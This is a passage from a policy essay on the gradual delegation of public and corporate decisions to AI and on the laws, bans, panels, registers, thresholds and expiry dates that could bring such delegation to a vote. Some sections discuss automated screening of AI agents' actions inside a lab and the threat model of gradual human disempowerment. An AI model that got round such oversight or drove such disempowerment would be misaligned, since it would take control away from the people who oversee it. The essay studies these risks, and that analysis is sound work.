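| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 24.5 | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 9.5 |

Each step gains the agency 3, so a step is worth taking if it harms the public by less than 3. The agency and the public together would therefore do best if the agency stopped at step 3. An agency that ignores the harm to the public takes all ten steps, and so does one that cares about the public but assumes that every step will do as little harm as the first.

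Suppose the agency realises its mistake, and undoing a step costs 4 because the agency has to hire and train people. Undoing a step also gives up the gain of 3, so it is worthwhile only if it spares the public more than 7. Steps 10, 9 and 8 each cost the public more than that, but step 7 costs only 6.5. The agency should go back to step 7 and stop there, although it should never have gone past step 3. Returning to step 3 would improve the net result by 24.5 but cost 28. If undoing a step cost 6.5 or more, the agency would have no reason to undo any of them.

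The numbers are invented. The model assumes that a dollar matters equally to the agency and the public, and that every step brings the agency the same gain and takes the same effort to undo. But the most important assumption is that each step costs the public more than the one before. If each step cost the public a steady 1, taking all ten would be best, with a net gain of 20. Lifts once had human operators, and hardly anyone thinks society should have stopped halfway through replacing them. Anyone who uses the model to argue against delegating a particular kind of work has to show that the later steps do more harm than the earlier ones.

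### Losing the ability to refuse

One reason to expect accelerating harm is deskilling, the loss of human ability in a task because a machine now does it. The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in August 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors then performed some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

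Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every 100 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would probably have found a few months earlier.

But the study was observational, so the groups may have differed. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies after introducing the AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention, which they could correct more quickly. Randomised trials have found that this kind of AI helps doctors find more adenomas, so patients may still be better off while it is on. The study matters more for what happens when the AI is off or wrong, or when a hospital wants to stop using it. A hospital that tracked only its results with AI would have missed the decline.

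Skills can also disappear because nobody learns them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, firms have less reason to train staff for it and students have less reason to learn it, even if AI can't yet do it well. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary.

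Software may be an early example. Employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing, according to Quartz's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Higher interest rates and a hiring boom during the pandemic could explain part of the drop. Whatever the cause, firms that don't hire beginners now will have fewer experienced programmers in ten years to check what AI writes.

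### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can go beyond what the law allows. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with yearly totals from the tax office. When the two didn't match, the system could divide the yearly total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Averaging income over the year gives wrong results for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her total income was A$13,000, so averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported earning nothing. The system would flag her as having hidden income and owing money.

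Staff had averaged recipients' income before, but mainly when they couldn't get better evidence, for instance from an employer. From 2016 the agency left it to recipients to prove the figures wrong, and averaged their income if they didn't. It had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year and was soon starting up to 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that using averages in this way might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal ministers approved the following year stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, and that November the government conceded that the debt had no legal basis. In 2020 the government announced it would repay about A$720 million. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

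Ministers approved Robodebt, so it was not purely a case of creeping delegation, but they approved it as a better way to recover overpaid benefits. The changes that did the damage looked like administrative details: a last resort became routine, recipients had to disprove debts that officials previously had to prove, and staff stopped looking at most cases. Parliament would have had to consider these changes openly if the government had asked it to change the law.

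### AI that helps to build AI

Delegation is also growing quickly inside the companies that develop AI. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the 26% as work that AI completed "with only high-level supervision". Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models, so it has also delegated some of the measurement.

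According to Soni, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each action before an agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion of these decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Reviewing them all at one second each would take a person more than 31 years, so most of the screening must be automatic.

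METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

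Leading a quarter of the work is still far from replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could independently invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. But models are getting better at smaller research judgments. In an internal Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about what to do next at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. As Claude's judgment improves, researchers have better reason to accept its suggestions.

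People doing this work are worried about where it leads. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The employees and Anthropic have reason to ask for outside help, because a company that stopped at step 3 could lose its customers to one that went on to step 10.

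### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of competition could eventually lead humanity to lose control over society, even if no AI tries to seize power. They observe that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers can strike and consumers can boycott, but most of their influence is less deliberate. Firms pay wages because they need labour, and workers spend those wages on things they want. Governments have a reason to keep citizens educated and fairly content because citizens pay taxes and staff the offices.

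If AI does the work that people do now, governments and companies depend less on people. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. The companies that profit can spend some of the money influencing public opinion and the law, which makes it harder for voters to protect their economic position. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be effectively irreversible and might even lead to extinction. They don't think anyone has a plausible plan to prevent it, and they argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

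Delegation can grow this way without anyone wanting it, unlike the handover that some people favour. This process resembles the ten-step model at the scale of a whole society, except that each step weakens the people who might have objected to the next.

One objection is that being needed has never reliably protected people. Plantation owners depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them very cruelly. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians fear them because they vote. Norway's government has earned enormous sums from oil without becoming less democratic. So laws and voting rights may matter more than Kulveit and colleagues allow. They could reply that Norway still needs its citizens to work, and that pensioners benefit from institutions that working people maintain. The theory is hard to confirm or refute because no country has yet shown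 what happens to voting rights when the state needs almost nobody.

Another objection is that capable AI would help people notice the problem. AI advisers that served citizens faithfully could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This is a serious reply to the claim that people would drift into disempowerment without understanding it. It is less convincing where people understand the problem but competition prevents them from acting alone.

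The theory also gives little indication of how fast delegation will grow. Dean Ball points out that AI has caused much less unemployment than people would have predicted, which is some evidence that societies have time to respond. But the mechanism doesn't require everything to go wrong at once, and the growth in Claude's share of research suggests that some kinds of work could shift to AI much faster than others.

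### Learning from small steps

The best argument for gradual adoption is that people learn from it. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a large change and small mistakes are easier to correct. Amsterdam discovered in a limited pilot that Smart Check's bias had changed direction. A council that had voted years earlier to adopt the whole system at once would have known less, even after a long and well-informed debate.

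Delegation can also decrease. Anthropic's economic research found that by November 2025, Claude.ai users were again working together with the AI more often than handing tasks over to it completely, reversing the pattern in its previous report. The data is old by AI standards, and it covers individuals who could easily change their habits.

Going slowly helps only if the harm appears soon enough. Suppose the agency in the ten-step model does count the public's cost, but can see the cost of each step only after taking three more. Step 4 is the first that costs the public more than the agency gains, and the agency learns this only at step 7. If undoing a step costs 4, going back would cost more than it recovers, so the agency stays where it is. A cautious, well-meaning agency therefore ends up with a net result of −3.5, instead of the 4.5 it would have had by stopping at step 3.

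The delay is likely to be short when people quickly notice a bad result, such as when a spam filter hides an important email. It may be long when the harm is a loss of skill, because the loss shows only when staff work without the machine. The Polish researchers could measure a decline after three months because the doctors were still doing some colonoscopies unaided. An agency that had removed the old procedure everywhere would have no unaided work to compare.

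### Which step could a legislature have caught?

Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that people have by far the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit make it hard to change. This suggests that a legislature should act at the first step. But David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (also 1980) that while a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its effects to say how to control it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

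The best time to ask whether AI should be deciding claims at the benefits agency was when the agency stopped replacing staff. The saving would have appeared in its budget, which legislatures examine. By then the agency also had a year or more of results, and most of its caseworkers could still do the job. A vote on the original advice tool would have achieved little, since caseworkers could ignore it and nobody knew how well it worked. The later change of default mattered more, but it was a software setting that no legislator would have heard of.

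A budget item is useful only if legislators know what it means. Robodebt appeared in Australia's 2015 budget as part of a plan to save money on welfare, with no indication that the calculation behind it might be unlawful. A Senate committee investigated after people complained, and in June 2017 it recommended putting the system on hold. But the committee could only give advice, and the government continued the system for more than two years.

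The growth of AI-led research at a private company doesn't appear in any public budget. It happens before the company has released anything, so a law that covers only products on the market could miss it. Automated AI research and companies' internal use of their own AI are two of the three subjects that the governance team at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, works on, according to *Apollo Update May 2026*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measurements that companies could use in their safety plans and policymakers could use to write reporting requirements. It adds that some of the figures may be too sensitive to share with anyone but governments or auditors.

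Anthropic already publishes some figures voluntarily to give "society an opportunity to decide how to use this information", as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Most employers disclose much less about delegation. But Anthropic chooses what to measure and could stop publishing if the numbers became embarrassing.

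Reports also arrive after the event, which makes Quinn's advice to fix a stopping point beforehand relevant. The capability limits that OpenAI favours would be such stopping points. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing them partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit.

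A limit also needs someone to judge whether a company has reached it. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Two well-informed groups could look at much the same evidence and not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

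A legislature that waits for such questions to settle before debating them will probably be too late. Between March and August 2026, Claude's share of the research rose from 1% to 26%, while Germany's health ministers got only as far as commissioning a legal opinion on who may pass a triage law.

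## Laws and procedures that make delegation a public decision

A legislature can't vote on every software setting, but it can decide in advance which changes officials may make on their own. It can ban some uses of AI, require officials to get permission before they automate a kind of decision, or require another vote when a system's role grows. Governments have tried most of these measures, though not always on AI.

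| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | Does it catch small steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by statute | An authority wants to take people out of a decision | The legislature | Usually only the last one |
| Ban | Someone wants to sell or use a listed kind of AI | The legislature, or officials | Only if a step crosses the listed line |
| Public comment and court review | An agency makes a new rule | The agency, then a court if someone sues | Only if the step counts as a rule |
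| Citizens' panel | Somebody convenes one | Residents chosen by lot, who usually only advise | Not unless it meets again |
| Public register | An authority starts using a system | Nobody: it only informs | Yes, if officials keep it up to date |
| Threshold | Use grows past a set point | Whoever the law names | Yes, if someone measures the growth |
| Expiry date | The date arrives | The legislature, again | Yes, but only when the date comes |
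| Duty to keep human capacity | Nothing: it always applies | The legislature sets it | No, but it makes them easier to undo |

### Permission by statute

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person explicitly consents, or where a law allows the automation and protects people's rights. A government that wants to decide benefit claims entirely by computer will therefore usually need a law that allows it.

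Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in a chapter on Germany for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, explain that the legislature, not the administration, therefore decides which procedures are suitable. This is close to what supporters of public approval want. A similar rule might have forced Australia's government to put Robodebt's method before parliament.

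German authorities have so far issued few fully automated decisions under section 35a, including broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations. A looser rule lets tax offices automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Bavaria's 2022 law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions and instead requires regular checks of the algorithms.

The ban on automating discretion should keep value judgments like the benefits agency's *w* with people. But an agency can write internal guidelines on how its officials use their discretion, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe automation based on such guidelines as a borderline case. If such automation is lawful, the agency's managers could fix *w* in a guideline, announce that no discretion remains, and automate the rest. The legal consequences of breaking section 35a are also mild. Scholars tend to think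 that a decision automated without permission is unlawful but not void, and that courts may sometimes disregard the breach as an error of form.

A bigger gap is that these rules apply only when a machine decides alone. German law does not strongly restrict systems that only advise, and authorities already use them widely. An agency could avoid section 35a as Green described, by paying someone to click "approve".

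The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It held that a score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. One commentator whom Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite objects that the ruling replaces the clear question of whether a person took part with the vague one of how much that person influenced the result, which a claimant may find hard to prove.

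Better records would make it easier to prove that an AI system, rather than an agency's staff, is making the decisions. Suppose an independent audit finds that 6% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and the agency's logs show that staff change 1% of all recommendations. Even if every change corrected an error, staff would be correcting only a sixth of the errors. A court could reasonably conclude that the system makes the decisions. Without the audit, the 1% would be weak evidence, because staff would also have little reason to change the recommendations of a very accurate system.

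### Finland legalises what it already does

Finland began automating administrative decisions before it had laws designed to govern them. In 2018, Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which examines whether bills fit the constitution, noticed that general administrative law left several questions about automated decisions unanswered. It later held that the GDPR was not a sufficient basis for automated decisions, that such decisions were unsuitable where officials have wide discretion, and that officials must remain accountable. It also told the government to study the problem as a whole before proposing any more separate rules for individual parts of the administration.

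By then authorities had been automating decisions for years. Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, the committee's opinion on the bill that followed, reports that the tax administration alone issued at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year. At ten minutes each, making these decisions by hand would take about 1,500 people working 1,600 hours a year. Parliament could still have refused to legalise the practice, but refusing had become expensive.

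Parliament approved the law in February 2023. It took effect that May, and authorities had 18 months to adapt their existing systems, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already supplied it. The system must follow rules that officials wrote beforehand. Hirvonen (2023) notes that the bill covered only rule-based automation, so it did not permit a model that learns from past cases, as Smart Check did, to make final decisions.

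The bill also required an authority to make a formal decision to introduce automation, and to tell people who receive an automated decision where to find that document. This puts the decision to delegate in writing, which creeping delegation does not, but the authority makes that decision rather than parliament. The committee objected that the bill's wording made the legality of automation depend on whether the authority itself had judged beforehand that cases needed no individual consideration. It asked for clearer wording, and said the bill could go ahead only if another part was clarified.

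The committee noticed another gap in the bill, which regulated the final decision but let authorities organise earlier stages as they saw fit. They could still let software pick which cases a person examines, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

The researchers Esko and Koulu read all the statements organisations submitted while officials drafted the law. According to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*, they found that citizens' views were "conspicuously absent" and that the process in effect aimed to keep existing automation running. Koulu said that hardly anyone in Finland asks, "What if we didn't digitalise everything?" Sweden had done even less, adding a provision to its administrative procedure act that allowed authorities to make decisions automatically. People soon found the provision too simple.

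Both parliaments voted, so automation had formal democratic authorization in both countries. But Sweden's legislators approved automation in general, without considering which decisions it suited. Finland's vote was more specific and did change the rules, for instance by giving people a free review by a human official. Approval is more than a formality when legislators could realistically say no, which is easiest before an agency depends on the system.

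### Bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The original list, which has applied since February 2025, includes scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment and inferring employees' or pupils' emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. It also includes predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts about a crime, so this rule also distinguishes advising from deciding.

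The EU amended the act in July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two bans, which took effect on December 2. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that they cover "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans target abusive products and don't return to people any decision that an institution had delegated to AI. The delay of many duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, matters more for delegation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that these duties will now apply only from 2027 or 2028.

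A ban is clear, and an agency can't satisfy it by hiring someone to approve whatever the AI decides. But legislators can only ban uses they have thought of. The act partly addresses this by requiring the European Commission to assess every year whether its list of banned uses needs changing.

The two largest American school districts imposed moratoriums on AI in September 2026. New York City's draft guidance in March had sorted uses of AI by risk into traffic-light categories and put almost all student use in yellow, which left the decision to each teacher (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Parents protested, and 29 of the 51 city council members signed a letter in June saying that parents and teachers had not been sufficiently involved in developing the guidance (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026).

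*NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) describes a one-year ban on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children, which New York City's mayor and schools chancellor announced on September 2. High schools may try five approved tools, with at most 50,000 students. Students with disabilities and those still learning English keep the software that helps them. Teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work, decide who moves up a grade or counsel a student in crisis. The city has thus listed a few decisions that people must make, as Nevada and Illinois did for therapy.

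The Los Angeles school district banned students of all ages from using generative AI on its devices for the whole school year. The elected school board had voted unanimously to limit screen time, but it had not voted on the AI ban. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators imposed the ban on their own authority and that board members learned of it at a committee meeting. Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the policy but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

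He was right to be, even though the ban was popular with the parents in the room. Amsterdam's council and the Los Angeles board both learned late what unelected staff had decided, which was to start using AI in Amsterdam and to stop its use in Los Angeles. Administrators who can impose a ban without a vote may also be able to lift it without one. Both districts had already banned ChatGPT once, around the start of 2023, and were moving towards allowing it within months.

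The bans also show how hard it is to block AI built into other products. Victor Lee, a Stanford professor interviewed in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), points out that presentation software, translation tools and search engines now contain generative AI. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's search results, but students can hardly avoid reading them.

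Google plans to give schools a switch that turns its AI on or off, according to Jiang (2026) in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*. This should make bans easier to enforce, but it also means that what a school can refuse depends partly on which switches a company chooses to build. A large district can press for better switches, since few companies want to lose hundreds of thousands of pupils, but a small one has much less influence.

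### Reasons, comments and courts

Congress has long had to give power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws on the law developed to address this problem. Its proposals are preliminary and concern AI that helps govern other AI, but they also suit an office that wants AI to decide claims.

The law limits what Congress may delegate. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and on questions of major significance Congress has to be extremely explicit. The "intelligible principle" requirement is weak in practice, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since the 1930s. The requirement to be explicit has stopped several large programmes. It would also make it risky for an agency to hand all its decisions to AI under an old law that only told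 the agency to pay benefits. The paper suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds for AI systems or the military use of autonomous AI, might have to stay with humans, or with AIs under close human instruction.

Agencies must also give their true reasons, not a justification invented later. A court can check whether an agency considered the evidence and explained itself, even if the judge doesn't know what the best decision would have been. A judge who understands nothing about machine learning could therefore ask why an agency chose one value of *w* over another.

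Before making most rules, an agency has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. In 2016 an Arkansas agency began to use an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to set how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many lost hours they relied on, and some sued. The state courts stopped the agency from using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice of the change. The courts did not forbid the use of algorithms for this purpose, and the state later introduced a different assessment system.

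A similar procedure could have given the patients who objected to Britain's liver score an answer that a court could review. But an agency that has answered every comment can still go ahead against the wishes of most people who commented. It can also avoid the procedure by treating a change as an internal matter, and a new default setting in its software can easily look like one. Courts usually act only after someone has been harmed and has found a lawyer.

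### Citizens' panels

In 2023, researchers in Australia convened a citizens' panel of 30 people, chosen by lot to reflect the country's diversity, and asked them under which circumstances, "if any", the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Although free to reject AI entirely, the panel accepted it under conditions after meeting online and then for a weekend in Sydney. It made 15 recommendations on matters such as fairness, patients' rights and the training of clinicians, but no government had promised to follow them.

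Two British juries in 2019 considered a narrower question but had more influence on policy. The country's data protection regulator and a health research centre asked 36 people to choose between accurate AI systems that gave no explanation for their decisions and less accurate ones that did. The juries preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator used the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Both options involved AI, so the results provide little evidence of whether people wanted AI to do the work.

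A panel's answer can also depend on who happens to be on it. If 55% of the public favours a policy, a random group of 30 people will contain a majority against it about 23% of the time, before any discussion. Organisers can reduce this problem by balancing the group for traits such as age and education, and discussion should change some minds for good reasons. Still, the role of chance is a reason to let a panel inform a legislature's vote rather than replace it. A legislature could require a panel before it considers a major delegation and require the minister to answer the panel's recommendations in public. The panel would also need the right to reject the delegation entirely.

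### Registers and thresholds

The least demanding response to creeping delegation is to make it visible. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in 2020. In 2024, Britain required government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in important decisions. That November, the *Guardian* found that no Whitehall department had added a record since the rule took effect. The government published a batch the following month, which suggests that the departments already had the systems and that embarrassment did more than the requirement to get the records published.

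A register is more useful if a change to an entry prompts a review. Estonia has a register like this for public databases, though not for AI, and it contains more than 1,300 databases and information systems (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2024). Before an authority creates a database or changes what an existing one collects, it must involve the data protection inspectorate, which assesses whether the collection is legitimate. But parliament often decides only that a database should exist, and leaves ministers to settle by decree what goes into it and which other agencies may see it. Critics say this lets the executive determine how far it may intrude on people's rights.

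In June 2026, Portland's school board voted unanimously to stop buying new generative AI software until staff had listed what the schools already used, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026). Staff who want new software now have a reason to finish the list.

A threshold goes further by requiring officials to get fresh approval when they cross it. Since 2022, California police have needed their elected governing body's approval for military-style equipment, including remote-controlled robots, and they need new approval to use it in a way that body has not approved. In November 2022, San Francisco's police proposed a policy that would let robots carrying explosives kill people in extreme cases. The city's Board of Supervisors approved it by 8 votes to 3. After a week of protest, the board reversed its decision by the same margin.

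In this rare case, elected representatives voted in public on whether a machine could be used to kill, and the public changed the result. Without the state law, the policy might have stayed an internal police document. The case did not involve delegation to AI, because a person would have controlled those robots.

San Francisco also shows that voters may dislike such controls. A 2019 ordinance required city departments to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before using new surveillance technology. In March 2024, voters passed a measure that lets the police use such technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Supporters of public approval have to accept this result, because the public decided it.

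For AI, the hard part is choosing what to measure. If the law required a vote once AI made half of a benefits agency's decisions, the agency could keep the official figure at zero by having someone approve each decision. The number of staff who can decide a claim without the system is harder to disguise. Suppose the law required a vote if the agency's 500 caseworkers fell below 400. If 10% left each year and the agency replaced nobody, it would have 405 after two years and about 365 after three. The vote would come in the third year, when deciding all one million claims without AI would mean about 2,700 for each caseworker instead of 2,000, which would be difficult but much easier than after a decade. The agency would also have to test its caseworkers, in case they were out of practice.

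### Expiry dates and human capacity

An expiry date forces a decision even if nobody has noticed a problem. France used one when it allowed AI to analyse surveillance video for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The 2023 law let the software look for things such as abandoned bags, dangerous crowding and people moving the wrong way, but not recognise faces. It set the trial to end in March 2025 and required an independent evaluation, which found that the software worked well for some of these tasks and poorly for others.

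Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, in a law on public transport safety. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put another extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The expiry date led to an evaluation and new votes and gave opponents several chances to object, but it did not make legislators wait for good results. By the time an expiry date arrives, the agencies that use a system and the companies that supply it have a strong interest in keeping it, while the people who might object have often stopped paying attention.

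An expiry date works better if someone has to prepare the next decision. In Los Angeles, a committee is to recommend rules for future years before the one-year ban ends, according to News From The States, and New York plans a committee that will report back. A legislature could also specify what evidence it wants, such as how well staff perform without the system, so that the agency has to collect it from the start.

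Some existing rules help keep people in practice so they could take work back from a machine, though this is mostly a side effect. German tax offices randomly select some automated returns for an official to check, and taxpayers can ask for an official to look at theirs. Bavaria's authorities must offer in-person advice and hearings when a procedure is fully automated. Under the Finnish bill, only a human could decide a request for review.

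These duties may preserve much less capacity than an agency would need. If 2% of a million claimants asked for a human review, the agency would have 20,000 cases. Ten caseworkers could handle these at 2,000 each. They could also train their successors, but they could not take over the machine's work at short notice.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that autopilots were eroding their skills. Three years later, the transport department's inspector general reported that the agency could not tell how often pilots did so. A rule that requires people to maintain a skill therefore also needs a way to test whether they do. A lost skill can be restored if there are still people who can teach it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because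 an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

### When the legislature is slow

AI can change faster than legislators act, which is a weakness of every instrument that needs a vote. Legislators are not always slow, however. The EU's 2026 amendments became law less than eight months after the European Commission proposed them, though they were hurried through partly to postpone duties that were about to apply.

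Under a rule like section 35a, people keep making the decision until the legislature acts, so a slow legislature delays useful systems. A list of bans like Article 5 allows AI to take over anything not on the list, so harmful systems can spread before the legislature bans them.

A legislature could limit both kinds of damage by approving small trials in advance. It might let the benefits agency use AI for 5% of its claims for 18 months, or 75,000 claims, as long as the old procedure continues for the rest. If the system makes errors in 6% of cases and staff in 10%, the trial spares 3,000 people a wrong decision. If the system's error rate is instead 20%, the trial causes 7,500 more wrong decisions than staff would have made, compared with 150,000 more if the agency had used the system for every claim over the same period. The permission lapses after 18 months unless the legislature votes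 to extend it.

This would work for public agencies, because the law already determines what they may do. But most of these laws and procedures don't apply to a private company's internal work. Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission for Claude to lead a quarter of its research, and no staffing threshold or expiry date requires the company to seek approval before that share grows.
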